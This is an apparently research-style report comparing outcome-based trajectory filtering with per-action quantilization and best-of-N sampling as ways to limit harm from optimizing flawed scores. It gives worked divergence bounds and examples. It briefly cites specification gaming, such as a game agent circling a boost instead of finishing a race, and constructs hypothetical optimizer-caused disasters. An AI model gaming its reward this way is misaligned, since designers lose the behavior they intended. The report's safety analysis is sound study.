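# Filtering whole demonstrations by outcome versus quantilizing each action

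## What are the two ways of imitating only the best human behavior?

Imitation learning trains a machine to do a task from records of people doing it. Its main advantage is that nobody has to write down everything that makes a performance good, because the records already contain much of it, including things people would forget to mention. The drawback is that plain imitation copies people's lapses too, so the machine ends up roughly as good as the average person in the records.

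The alternative to imitation is to write down a score and search for the behavior that maximizes it, but scores leave things out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several systems that scored well by doing something their designers did not want. One played the boat-racing game Coastrunners by circling forever through the same boost instead of finishing the race.

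To imitate only the best human behavior, a designer uses a score to choose which behavior to copy. Everything copied is still something people do, which limits the damage a bad score can do. The designer can score whole attempts at the task or single actions within an attempt, and the two methods are quite different.

Suppose 1,000 home bakers each bake one loaf of bread on camera. Each baker decides how much water to add, how to work the dough, how long to let it rise and how hot to run the oven. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, including the situations the baker faced, the actions they took and the finished loaf. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation, such as "if the dough is sticky, add flour with probability 0.6". A *scorer* is anything that ranks trajectories or actions from better to worse. Here, the scorer is a judge who marks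 each finished loaf out of ten.

*Behavior cloning* trains a policy on the records to predict the demonstrator's next action, without using the judge's marks. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) gives the standard formulation, maximum likelihood, which maximizes the average log-probability the policy assigns to the recorded actions. If 60% of the bakers who met a sticky dough added flour, the best-fitting policy adds flour to sticky dough 60% of the time.

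### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defined the compromise precisely in the 2016 workshop paper *Quantilizers*. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over the available options and ranks them by expected utility, the score each would get on average. It then picks at random from the top fraction, keeping the relative odds of the base distribution. MIRI's summary of the work, *New paper*, suggests weighting options by how likely a human is to choose them, and the rest of this report uses that base distribution. With a fraction of 1, the quantilizer is a plain imitator. As the fraction shrinks toward zero, it becomes an optimizer limited to things people might do.

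Quantilizing is more than a rule of thumb because it bounds the harm that the score misses. Let H(x) be the probability that a person takes option x, Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and p the fraction. Let c(x) be the harm from x that the score misses, which is assumed never to be negative.

1. The top options have total human probability p. Rescaling them to a total of 1 multiplies each by 1/p, and all other options drop to zero. So Q(x) ≤ H(x)/p for every x.
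2. Since c(x) is not negative, Q(x)c(x) ≤ H(x)c(x)/p.
3. Adding this up over all options, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/p times the human one.

If an option straddles the threshold, with part of its probability inside the top fraction and part outside, it gets only the probability left over. Carey proves that this is never more than H(x)/p.

Suppose one baker in 1,000 leaves the gas on, and the judge, who only tastes the bread, doesn't find out. With p = 0.1, the quantilizer leaves the gas on at most once in 100 loaves, and it reaches that rate only if all the careless bakers rank in the top tenth. If no baker ever takes an action, H(x) = 0 and the quantilizer never takes it either, even if the judge would have liked the result.

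The bound is relative to human behavior, so it gives little protection where ordinary behavior already carries large hidden costs. It also depends on hidden costs being non-negative. Suppose half of all bakers do hidden harm of 100 and the other half do hidden good of 100. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound at p = 0.1 is ten times zero, which is still zero. But if the whole top tenth comes from the harmful half, the quantilizer's average hidden cost is 100. Carey calculates that if no option has a hidden benefit above b, the guaranteed performance falls by a further (1/p − 1) × b, which is nine times b at p = 0.1. With no limit on hidden benefits or costs, only plain imitation keeps any guarantee.

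Taylor also showed that quantilization has the highest expected score of any rule that takes no option more than 1/p times as often as people do. To beat it, such a rule would have to shift probability toward better options, but the quantilizer already takes those as often as the limit allows.

### Selecting among finished attempts

Nothing in the definition settles what an "option" is. If it is a whole attempt, the result is *trajectory filtering*:

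1. Collect human attempts at the task, each with its full record.
2. Have the scorer give each finished attempt one number.
3. Sort the attempts by that number and keep the top fraction p.
4. Train a policy on the kept attempts by behavior cloning.
5. Run the policy, drawing each action from the probabilities it gives.

With 1,000 bakers and p = 0.1, the policy learns from the 100 best loaves and never encounters the other 900.

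Filtering whole demonstrations by outcome is common in offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed set of records without new attempts. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022) calls it top-% behavior cloning. *Dataset Distillation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls it percentile behavior cloning and gives the data from each attempt a weight of 1 if the outcome reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise, with the threshold set to keep the desired percentage. Neither paper presents it as a safety method, but Carey does. Carey describes quantilization itself as ranking the demonstrations and imitating those at the top, and trained quantilizers this way in three simulated tasks. At least one version of the quantilizer therefore takes only a few lines of code on top of ordinary imitation, although LessWrong's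 reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) surveys language-model training methods that resemble filtering demonstrations by outcome. They sample many answers from a model, discard those that fail a check and fine-tune the model on the rest. Some repeat this process several times. In these methods, the base distribution is the model's own output instead of human behavior, and p is the share of answers that pass.

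Filtering discards a lot of data. At p = 0.01, only ten of the thousand bakers remain, and a baker who was dropped for burning the loaf may still have kneaded it very well. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work* mainly criticizes top-% cloning for discarding attempts that can hold useful information about how the task works.

Another, subtler difficulty is that nobody can fully choose a trajectory, since part of it depends on the yeast and the oven. Carey therefore treats entire policies as the options. The 1/p bound holds arithmetically for the kept trajectories as a group, but whether it holds for the policy produced in step 4 depends on how faithfully that policy reproduces them. Carey notes that it may not, because the training data are only a sample of what people do and the trained policy only approximates the selected behavior.

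### Selecting at every step

If an option is a single action, the quantilizer has to choose again each time the situation changes. This is *per-action quantilization*:

1. Train a model of human actions on all the attempts, good and bad. Behavior cloning without a filter will do.
2. Build a scorer for actions, which estimates how well the attempt will turn out if the system takes a given action now.
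3. In the current situation, draw a batch of candidate actions from the human model and score them.
4. Pick one at random from the best-scored fraction r of the batch.
5. Take that action, observe what happens, and go back to step 3.

With r = 0.1, the system might sample 100 actions a person might take with this dough, score them all, and pick one of the best ten at random. All 1,000 bakers contribute to the human model. But unlike trajectory filtering, quantilizing requires a scorer that can judge an unfinished loaf.

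A well-studied, related procedure draws N candidate actions and takes the one with the highest score. *EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) builds an offline learning method on it, using only the two components above, a model of the demonstrators' actions and a learned score. Taking the best of ten resembles sampling from the top tenth, and the same kind of limit applies, because an action can be chosen only if at least one of the ten draws produces it, which is at most ten times as likely as a single draw producing it. The cutoff is more gradual, though. If no two candidates score alike, an action of exactly median quality is still chosen about 0.02 times as often as a person would take it, while a strict top-tenth rule would never choose it.

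Step 2 doesn't specify who bakes the rest of the loaf, and that can change which action is best. Suppose an ordinary dough always earns a 6. A very wet dough earns a 9 if the baker folds it gently and a 3 if the baker kneads it, and only one baker in ten knows to fold. If a person takes over after the water goes in, the wet dough's expected score is 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.6, so the ordinary dough is the better choice. If the quantilizer itself carries on with r = 0.1, it will fold at the next step, because folding is the top tenth of what people do there. The wet dough then earns a 9 and is the better choice.

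Ghasemipour and colleagues make the difference precise. They score an action by adding its immediate reward to the discounted expected score of the next action. If the next action is an ordinary draw from the demonstrators' behavior, the result is the action's value when a person continues from there. If it is the best of N draws, the calculation converges to the action's true value when a system that picks the best of N at every step continues instead. The two scores are identical at N = 1. Raising N never lowers the second score, and as N grows it approaches the value of the best policy that uses only actions the demonstrators might take.

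Scores that assume a person continues after the action are easier to get. Each is the average final mark of the bakers who took that action in that situation. No baker ever finished a loaf the way the quantilizer would, so scores that assume the quantilizer continues have to be estimated backward from the last step. Each estimate relies on later ones, which makes errors a bigger worry. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that a very large N raises the chance of drawing an action the demonstrators would not have taken, for which the learned score may be badly wrong. They therefore treat a modest N as a safeguard in itself. Trajectory filtering doesn't need to estimate how an attempt would end, because a person finished every attempt it ranks.

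### Probability ratio and KL divergence

Comparing the two methods requires a measure of how far a new behavior is from human behavior. The *probability ratio* is how many times as likely something is under the new behavior as under human behavior. For example, if 20% of bakers run the oven very hot and 80% run it at moderate heat, while a new policy does each half the time, the ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the hot oven and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the moderate one.

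The *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) condenses these ratios into one number. Take the natural logarithm of each ratio, then average, weighting by how often the new behavior does each thing:

0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.5 × ln 0.625 ≈ 0.458 − 0.235 = 0.223 nats.

A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The divergence is zero only if the two behaviors are identical.

The largest ratio between the new policy's probability of doing something and people's probability of doing it limits hidden harm, but the KL divergence does not. If people do something once in a million attempts and the new policy does it once in a thousand, the ratio is 1,000, yet this adds only about 0.007 nats to the divergence. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence and still make some rare disaster a thousand times more likely.

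For trajectory filtering, the two measures agree. The kept trajectories have total human probability p, so filtering makes each one exactly 1/p times as likely as before and gives the discarded ones probability zero. The logarithm is log(1/p) for every kept trajectory, so the average is also log(1/p). Keeping half the attempts gives 0.69 nats, keeping a tenth gives 2.30, and keeping a hundredth gives 4.61. The limit for the entire attempt is log(1/p) for both a four-step loaf and a four-hundred-step wedding cake, whereas per-action quantilization has a limit of log(1/r) at each step, so its total can grow with the length of the task.

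Ties at the threshold can lower the divergence. Suppose 6% of loaves score 10, another 8% score 9, and p = 0.1. Filtering keeps all the tens and a random half of the nines, so a loaf with a 10 becomes ten times as likely as before and a loaf with a 9 five times as likely. Tens then make up 60% of the kept attempts and nines 40%, which gives a divergence of 0.6 × ln 10 + 0.4 × ln 5 ≈ 2.03 nats instead of 2.30. If the judge gave every loaf the same score, filtering would keep a random tenth of all attempts and the divergence would be zero.

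This saving depends on how the rule treats ties. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the quantilizer so that tied options share the remaining probability in proportion to the base distribution, which matches the random draw among the nines. Carey lets the designer put tied options in any fixed order, so at most one option straddles the threshold. With thousands of distinct trajectories, that option has little effect, and the divergence returns to almost exactly log(1/p).

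## How far can each method depart from what people do?

Trajectory filtering has one limit for the whole attempt. Per-action quantilization has a limit at every step, and these limits multiply.

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its T actions and of the environment's responses, such as the dough rising slowly on a cold day, each given everything that came before it. Per-action quantilization multiplies each action's probability by at most 1/r and leaves the environment's probabilities unchanged, so it can make a trajectory up to (1/r)^T times as likely as it is among people. Filtering can make a trajectory at most 1/p times as likely, whatever T is. With r = 0.1 and p = 0.01, the limit for a single action is 10 under quantilization and 100 under filtering. For ten actions, the quantilization limit rises to 10 billion, while the filtering limit is still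 100.

Suppose a kitchen disaster requires ten particular actions in a row, and at each step one person in ten would take the dangerous action. People then cause the disaster with probability 0.1^10 = 10^−10. Filtering at p = 0.01 can raise this to at most 10^−8. Per-action quantilization at r = 0.1 can make the disaster certain, because if the scorer ranks the dangerous action first at each step, that action fills the entire top tenth and the system always takes it.

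Both figures are worst cases, and ten dangerous actions are unlikely to all rank first by coincidence. They might all rank first if the disaster also leads to a high score, like the endless loop in Coastrunners. The first dangerous action's expected score then depends on who is assumed to finish the attempt. If a person takes over after that action, the other nine follow with probability 10^−9, so the high score they lead to adds almost nothing to the first action's expected score. If the quantilizer continues, all nine can follow, and the first action's expected score fully reflects the high score they lead to.

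According to MIRI's summary, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, in a two-round game, a player names a number between 0 and 1 each round and scores that number. People pick uniformly at random. Quantilizing each round separately at r = 1/8 gives two numbers above 0.875, which people produce in one of 64 games on average. Quantilizing the pair at p = 1/8 gives any two numbers that add up to at least 1.5. If hidden harm occurs only when both numbers exceed 0.875, the first method makes it 64 times as likely as when people play, and the second makes it eight times as likely.

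### A cake with 100 choices

Suppose making a wedding cake involves 100 separate choices, each either good or bad. Bakers choose well half the time, independently at each choice. The judge's score is exactly the number of good choices, so the average baker scores 50.

Filtering at p = 0.01 keeps every cake with at least 63 good choices and most with 62. The kept cakes average about 63 good choices.

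Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 makes the good choice every time and scores 100. But it always produces the same one of the 2^100 sequences of choices that were equally likely before, so that sequence becomes 2^100 (about 10^30) times as likely. The KL divergence is 100 × ln 2 = 69.3 nats, compared with 4.6 for filtering.

A fairer comparison sets the same limit on how much more likely each method can make any sequence than it is when people act. If that limit is 100, per-action quantilization over 100 steps needs (1/r)^100 = 100, which gives r ≈ 0.955. The system then drops only the worst 4.5% of what people do at each step. It chooses well with probability 0.5/0.955 ≈ 0.524 and averages about 52 good choices per sequence.

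Quantilizing each action leaves nearly all of the permitted departure unused. Each good choice is 1.047 times as likely as it was among people, and these factors multiply to 100 only on a perfect cake, which the system makes about once in 10^28 attempts. A typical cake from this system has 52 good choices and is only 1.08 times as likely as it was among people. Filtering makes every cake it keeps 100 times as likely, or close to it.

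### Why filtering wins under the same cap

The gap between 63 and 52 follows from Taylor's optimality theorem, applied to whole trajectories. Filtering at p = 0.01 makes the best cakes as likely as possible if no trajectory can become more than 100 times as likely as it is in human demonstrations.

The theorem covers per-action quantilization at r = 0.955, as well as versions that use a different r at each step or adjust r to the score so far. None of them can average more than filtering's 63 while keeping every ratio at or below 100. A step-by-step policy can match the 63 on this cake, but it must track how many good choices it has already made.

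The theorem assumes that the designer can choose the distribution over trajectories freely. This is true in the cake example because the outcome depends only on the choices made. When luck also affects the outcome, the limit of 1/p can fail after training.

The limit also caps how often the method succeeds. If one baker in a million can make a particular sugar sculpture, filtering at p = 0.01 produces it at most once in 10,000 attempts. A designer who wants something people almost never do has to accept a large ratio somewhere.

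### A limit on KL divergence is a different limit

Work on language models usually measures departure in KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says it is customary to compare methods by plotting their score against their KL divergence from the original model. Filtering is no longer the best rule on this measure.

The rule with the highest average score for a given KL divergence multiplies the probability of each option by e^(score/β), where β is a positive constant, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β favors high scores more strongly. The cake's score is a sum over its choices, so the multiplier for a whole cake is the product of one multiplier per choice. The best rule therefore makes the good choice with the same probability at every step. At a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, that probability is just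 over 0.65 and the average score is about 65.

Softly favoring the good choice at every step yields two more good choices than filtering does, but it can also make some cakes far more likely, relative to how often people make them, than filtering can. A perfect cake becomes about 2.7 × 10^11 times as likely as it is among people. Perfect cakes are still too rare to matter, but very good cakes are not. Suppose any cake with at least 80 of the features the judge likes is so tall that it topples once the judge has left. People make such a cake about once in 1.8 billion attempts, filtering at p = 0.01 makes one about once in 18 million, and softly favoring the good choice at every step makes one about once in 1,200.

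The ten-step disaster shows how little a KL limit rules out. Consider a policy that carries out all ten steps with probability 0.22 and otherwise behaves as people do. Its KL divergence is

0.22 × ln(0.22/10^−10) + 0.78 × ln 0.78 ≈ 4.5 nats.

This is slightly less than filtering at p = 0.01 uses, yet filtering can't cause the disaster more than once in 100 million attempts.

Adding a bonus for humanlike behavior to the score doesn't solve the problem either. Carey's 2019 forum post *When to use quantilization* points out that a system that maximizes such a mixture tends to settle on a single action. The ratio for that action is then 1 divided by its human probability, which has no upper limit when there is a continuous range of actions. An adversary choosing which actions carry the hidden harm would put all of it on that one.

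The KL divergence and the largest ratio belong to the same family of measures, the *Rényi divergences*. Let Q(x) be the new probability of option x and H(x) the human one. The Rényi divergence of order α is

D_α = ln(average of (Q(x)/H(x))^(α−1)) / (α − 1),

with the average taken under the new behavior. As α approaches 1 this becomes the KL divergence, and as α grows without limit it becomes the logarithm of the largest ratio. Higher orders give more weight to large ratios. For the policy that softly favors good choices, the divergence is 4.6 nats at order 1, 8.7 at order 2 and 26.3 at infinite order. For filtering it is about 4.6 at every order, because every kept trajectory has nearly the same ratio.

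Suppose a designer maximizes the score minus a penalty proportional to one of these divergences. Order 1 gives the soft rule with its exponential multipliers, infinite order gives a quantilizer, and the orders in between give compromises between the two.

The protection against rare harm changes with the order. At order 2, the probability of any event is at most the square root of the product of e^(D₂) and its human probability. A limit of 4.6 nats therefore keeps the probability of the ten-step disaster below √(100 × 10^−10) = 10^−4. That is far lower than the 0.22 possible under a KL limit of the same size, but 10,000 times higher than the 10^−8 guaranteed by a limit on the largest ratio.

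### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling works for whole attempts as well as for single actions. The system makes N complete attempts in the style of a person, scores each and returns the best. A comment on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-N as simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good.

Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probabilities for choosing the best of N attempts. Let F be the chance that a random attempt scores no higher than a given one, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. If different attempts never tie, the given attempt is chosen with probability F^N − (F⁻)^N. As with single actions, this is at most N times the attempt's original probability, so the largest possible ratio is the same as for filtering at p = 1/N.

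The KL divergence is lower, at about log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every output is so improbable that the N draws rarely include the same one twice. With two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, the divergence cannot exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula gives 3.6 nats at N = 100 and keeps growing with N.

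On the wedding cake, the best of 100 attempts averages 62.5 good choices, while filtering at p = 0.01 averages 63.3 with the same largest ratio. Best-of-N averages slightly less because sometimes all 100 attempts are mediocre and it still returns one of them.

At the same KL divergence from the original model, best-of-N is more likely than filtering to outscore a fresh draw from that model. Beirami and colleagues use this measure of success to compare best-of-N with rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until an attempt reaches a threshold. Rewind-and-repeat produces the same distribution as filtering, with p equal to the share of attempts that reach the threshold. If ties are negligible, the chance of outscoring a fresh draw is 1 − p/2 for rewind-and-repeat and N/(N + 1) for best-of-N. At p = 0.1, rewind-and-repeat has a 95% chance and a KL divergence of 2.30 nats. The best of 26 has a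 96.3% chance at almost exactly the same KL divergence, but it can make an attempt up to 26 times as likely as under the original model, compared with 10 times for rewind-and-repeat. It also needs 26 draws, while rewind-and-repeat needs ten on average. Beirami and colleagues accordingly find rewind-and-repeat more effective at raising the score for a given amount of computation.

Best-of-N used at every step compounds like per-action quantilization, with a limit of N^T. Even two draws per choice raise the average cake to 75 good choices and the largest ratio to about 4 × 10^17.

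| Rule for the 100-choice cake | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Largest ratio | Chance of 80 or more good choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 0 | 1 | 6 × 10^−10 |
| Per-action quantilization, r = 0.955 | 52.4 | 0.1 | 100 | 9 × 10^−9 |
| Best of 100 whole cakes | 62.5 | 3.6 | 100 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| Filtering, p = 0.01 | 63.3 | 4.6 | 100 | 6 × 10^−8 |
| Softly favoring good choices | 65.1 | 4.6 | 3 × 10^11 | 8 × 10^−4 |
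| Best of 2 at every choice | 75 | 13.1 | 4 × 10^17 | 0.15 |
| Per-action quantilization, r = 0.5 | 100 | 69.3 | 10^30 | 1 |

A larger N also puts more weight on the scorer's mistakes. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant that picks one of the N candidates at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. The paper's theory and experiments indicate that this softer choice reduces the damage from optimizing a flawed score, especially when the score is a poor guide to real quality. The ratio is still at most N, because the output must be one of the N draws.

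### When harm adds up step by step

The case for per-action quantilization is that many kinds of harm don't depend on an exact sequence of actions. If a baker wastes a little butter at each step, for example, the total harm is the sum of those losses. For such harm, the factor (1/r)^T greatly overstates the risk.

Suppose the hidden cost of an attempt is the sum of the costs of its actions, none of them negative. Suppose also that in every state, the action a person would take costs at most c on average. Per-action quantilization takes no action more than 1/r times as often as a person would in the same state, so its average cost at each step is at most c/r. Over T steps, its average total cost is at most Tc/r. Both this limit and the human limit of Tc grow in proportion to the length of the task.

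Suppose every good choice on the wedding cake wastes one spoonful of butter and bad choices waste none. People waste 50 spoonfuls on average, so the average waste per choice is c = 0.5. Filtering at p = 0.01 wastes about 63 spoonfuls. Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 wastes 100, which is exactly Tc/r. This doubles both the score and the waste compared with people's averages, which may be worthwhile. The ratio of 10^30 doesn't matter here because no particular sequence of choices is especially harmful.

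The general guarantee can even be tighter for per-action quantilization than for filtering. If costs add up and people's average cost is exactly c in every state, the bound for r = 0.5 is twice the human total, while the 1/p bound for filtering at p = 0.01 is 100 times that total. Filtering stays far below its bound in the butter example, but it could reach the bound if all the harm came from one rare action that every top-scoring attempt included.

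The argument fails when harm depends on how actions combine. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and human traders would choose either with equal probability. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as software. Some sequence of trades would produce a dangerous program. At r = 0.5, no single trade becomes more than twice as likely, so a designer who assumed that harm adds up across actions would expect at most twice the human harm. But the whole sequence can become up to 2^1,000,000 times as likely, which is enough for the system to write the dangerous program with certainty.

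This is possible but far-fetched. Scoring trades only by profit gives no reason to favor those particular ones, so ordinary per-action quantilization would almost certainly never produce them. It is hard to find an assumption about costs that permits ordinary per-action selection but rules out the dangerous sequence. Assuming that costs add up still permits the sequence, and limiting the ratio of every whole trajectory also forbids ordinary selection.

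The condition that people's actions cost at most c in *every* state is also demanding, because it has to hold in every state the system reaches, including ones that people rarely enter and may handle badly. If costs are assigned to states, a designer can instead limit the ratio of the system's probability of being in each state to a person's, averaged over the attempt. The total cost is then at most that limit times the human total, even if some states are much more dangerous than others. When the number of states is finite and future rewards and costs shrink by a constant factor per step, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the policy that best trades off the score against this ratio.

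## At which steps does trajectory filtering change behavior?

Trajectory filtering at fraction p has a budget of log(1/p) nats for the whole attempt. Each step's share depends on how much the action there affects the attempt's chance of ending in the kept fraction, and the designer does not set it. If the action at a step doesn't affect that chance, people in the kept attempts act there as people usually do. The derivation below and its worked examples are original, except where they name a paper.

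### The KL chain rule

The *chain rule* splits the KL divergence of a sequence into one part per item. Take the divergence for the first item, then add the divergence for each later item given everything before it, averaged over the beginnings that the new behavior produces. For two items, x followed by y, the rule is

KL(Q(x,y) ‖ H(x,y)) = KL(Q(x) ‖ H(x)) + average over x of KL(Q(y|x) ‖ H(y|x)),

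where H is the human probability, Q is the new one, and the average uses Q. *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) gives the rule in this form, and applying it repeatedly covers an attempt of any length.

When two policies act in the same environment, each of the environment's responses has the same probability under both, so these probabilities cancel when the policies' trajectories are compared. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) proves that the divergence between the two policies' trajectories is therefore the expected sum of the divergences between their action choices.

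The environment's responses don't cancel when we compare the kept attempts with all human attempts, because filtering can change how common a response is. The best loaves tend to come from bakers whose yeast happened to be lively, so lively yeast is more common among the kept attempts than among all attempts.

### The chance of being kept

Let h be the history of an attempt so far, and let V(h) be the chance that a human attempt with that history ends up in the kept fraction. V starts at p and ends at 1 if the attempt is kept or 0 if it is discarded.

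Suppose 200 of the 1,000 bakers rest their dough overnight and 800 rest it briefly, and the best 100 include 60 of the overnight group and 40 of the brief group. V is therefore 0.1 before the choice, 0.3 after an overnight rest, and 0.05 after a brief one. The overnight group makes up 20% of all bakers but 60% of those kept, so filtering makes the overnight rest three times as common. That factor is 0.3/0.1, the ratio of V after the action to V before it.

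The same holds for any action a after any history h:

1. Among human attempts with history h, a share H(a|h) × V(h,a) take action a and end up in the kept fraction.
2. A share V(h) end up in the kept fraction, whatever action they take.
3. Dividing the first share by the second gives the action's probability among kept attempts: Q(a|h) = H(a|h) × V(h,a)/V(h).

The environment's responses follow the same rule. If response e comes after action a, filtering multiplies its probability by V(h,a,e)/V(h,a).

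*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* derives a formula for policies that aim at a chosen final score. The formula multiplies the demonstrator's probability of an action by the chance of that score after the action, then divides by the chance of that score before the action. The same formula applies to filtering if the chance of that score is replaced with the chance that the trajectory ends up in the kept fraction.

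*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney et al., 2019) uses this kind of ratio to measure how relevant an action was to an outcome. A ratio of 1 means the action was irrelevant, a higher ratio means it made the outcome more likely, and a lower ratio means it made the outcome less likely.

### Why the terms add up to log(1/p)

Multiply these factors along one kept attempt. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving V at the end divided by V at the start, which is 1/p. The logarithms of the factors therefore add up to exactly log(1/p) on every kept attempt, not just on average. (If filtering keeps tied attempts at random, V ends below 1 for those attempts and their total is smaller.)

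Suppose that, in the bread example, the yeast is equally likely to be lively or sluggish, whatever the baker does, and that everything after that is up to the baker. The table tracks the 100 kept loaves, with each term in nats and rounded.

| Kept loaves | Number | Resting time | Yeast | Later actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight rest, lively yeast | 50 | +1.10 | +0.51 | +0.69 | 2.30 |
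| Overnight rest, sluggish yeast | 10 | +1.10 | −1.10 | +2.30 | 2.30 |
| Brief rest, lively yeast | 30 | −0.69 | +0.41 | +2.59 | 2.30 |
| Brief rest, sluggish yeast | 10 | −0.69 | −0.69 | +3.69 | 2.30 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.20 | 1.72 | 2.30 |

A term is negative when something lowered the attempt's chances but the baker recovered later. The averages can't be negative, because each is a KL divergence between the distributions of what happens at that step in kept attempts and in human attempts generally.

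Researchers can measure V(h) directly in language models because they can restart a model from any point in its answer as often as they like. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this for mathematics problems, using the share of restarts that reach the correct answer. The base distribution is the model's own output, and the kept attempts are the correct ones. The paper also proves that, among correct attempts, the average of V never falls from one token (a word or piece of a word) to the next.

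V rises much less steadily in individual attempts. On problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, it rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of correct solutions, depending on the model.

In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for single tokens at which the chance of a correct answer drops sharply. In one correct solution, a token cut the chance from 0.69 to 0.34, and a later one cut it from 0.44 to 0.16. The chance recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and began correcting its arithmetic. The two drops contribute −0.71 and −1.01 nats to that solution's total. Of the 358 solutions with at least one such token, 32% still reached the correct answer.

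Filtering therefore doesn't remove mistakes that people often recover from. An action that halves the chance of success becomes half as common, and disappears only if no demonstration containing it is kept. Per-action quantilization would drop it entirely if it ranked below the threshold.

### Actions and luck

The budget covers both actions and luck. In the bread example, the actions account for 0.38 + 1.72 = 2.10 nats and the yeast for the other 0.20. A trained policy can copy only the actions, because it can't control whether its yeast is lively.

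*Skill or Luck?* (Pan and Schölkopf, 2024) splits an attempt's score in a similar way. It treats the environment's randomness as the moves of an imaginary player called nature. The score is then the average score plus the effects of the person's actions, called skill, plus the effects of nature's moves, called luck. The split of log(1/p) is the counterpart for probability ratios.

They illustrate luck with two people who choose their own lottery numbers, only one of whom wins. Suppose one ticket in a million wins, and a designer keeps only the winners. V stays at one in a million whichever numbers a person chooses, so filtering doesn't change the choice, and the entire budget of 13.8 nats goes to the draw. A policy trained on the winners therefore picks numbers the way everyone else does.

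*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) builds this distinction into training. Its policy conditions on a learned summary of how an attempt went. Training prevents the summary from carrying any information about rewards or later situations beyond what the history and the latest action already provide. In effect, the luck terms must all be zero, so only actions can account for the difference between attempts.

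The action part can still include guesswork. In up to 20% of the correct solutions that Bachmann and colleagues examined, V stayed low until close to the end and then jumped. They link almost all of these late jumps to the model guessing the answer. The model itself produced the guess, so it counts as an action in the formula, and filtering rewards it as much as a sound deduction.

### How strongly a step changes

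Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out exactly how much imitating successes changes behavior at a given state. Take the chance of success after each action a person might choose there, with people carrying on afterward. Divide the standard deviation of these chances by their mean, and square the result. Russo calls this the *action-influence* and proves that it equals two other quantities:

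- the relative gain in the chance of success from choosing this one action as successful people did and then carrying on as people normally do;
- the size of the change in behavior, measured by the χ² divergence, which is the average of (Q/H − 1)² under human behavior.

For the choice of resting time, all three equal 1. A baker who rests the dough overnight 60% of the time, and otherwise bakes like everyone else, reaches the top tenth with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2, double the original 0.1.

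The KL divergence at a step is at most ln(1 + action-influence), so it is small when the influence is small and zero when the influence is zero.

Filtering therefore changes behavior little when actions matter only slightly. Russo gives the example of a two-armed slot machine where one arm pays out 49.5% of the time and the other 50.5%, and people pull each equally often. Keeping only the successful pulls raises the better arm's share from 50% to 50.5%, and the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Of the budget of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, only 0.00005 goes to changing the choice of arm, and the rest goes to selecting pulls that happened to pay out.

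Per-action quantilization at r = 0.5 with an exact scorer would always pull the better arm and succeed 50.5% of the time. *TreeHCA* (2026) notes that when outcomes are either success or failure, the ratio V(h,a)/V(h) ranks actions by their expected reward. So filtering favors the same action as a per-action scorer that evaluates each action with a person continuing afterward. Filtering scales each action's probability in proportion to its chance of success, whereas per-action quantilization uses only the ranking, regardless of how large an action's advantage is.

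That helps if the ranking is right. For the slot machine, the scorer would need about 20,000 recorded pulls of each arm before the difference between them reached two standard errors.

### Ten steps, of which only one matters

Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step people choose each of ten actions equally often. Only the seventh step affects the outcome, and only one of its ten actions leads to success. People succeed 10% of the time, so filtering at p = 0.1 keeps exactly the successful demonstrations.

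V stays at 0.1 for six steps, rises to 1 when the person takes the right action at step seven, and remains there. All 2.30 nats of divergence occur at step seven. Every kept attempt has the right action at that step, and the other nine steps are ordinary human behavior.

If per-action quantilization has the same limit on how much likelier any attempt can become, divided evenly among the ten steps, then (1/r)^10 = 10 and r = 0.794. The right action at step seven has probability 0.1/0.794 = 0.126, so success rises only from 10% to 12.6%. Nine-tenths of the allowance goes to the other nine steps, where it can't improve the outcome. A designer could match filtering by setting r = 0.1 at step seven and r = 1 everywhere else, but would have to know in advance which step matters.

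With r = 0.1 at every step, success is certain. If the scorer is exact, all ten actions tie at each irrelevant step, and breaking the ties at random leaves human behavior there unchanged. Per-action quantilization and filtering then produce the same attempts with the same probabilities, and both diverge from human behavior by 2.30 nats.

A learned scorer will rarely give ten actions exactly equal scores. If it scores one of them even 0.001 too high, quantilizing at r = 0.1 selects that action every time, which adds 2.30 nats at that step and up to 20.7 nats over the nine irrelevant steps.

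| Rule for the ten-step task | Success | Nats at step seven | Nats at the other nine steps |
|---|---|---|---|
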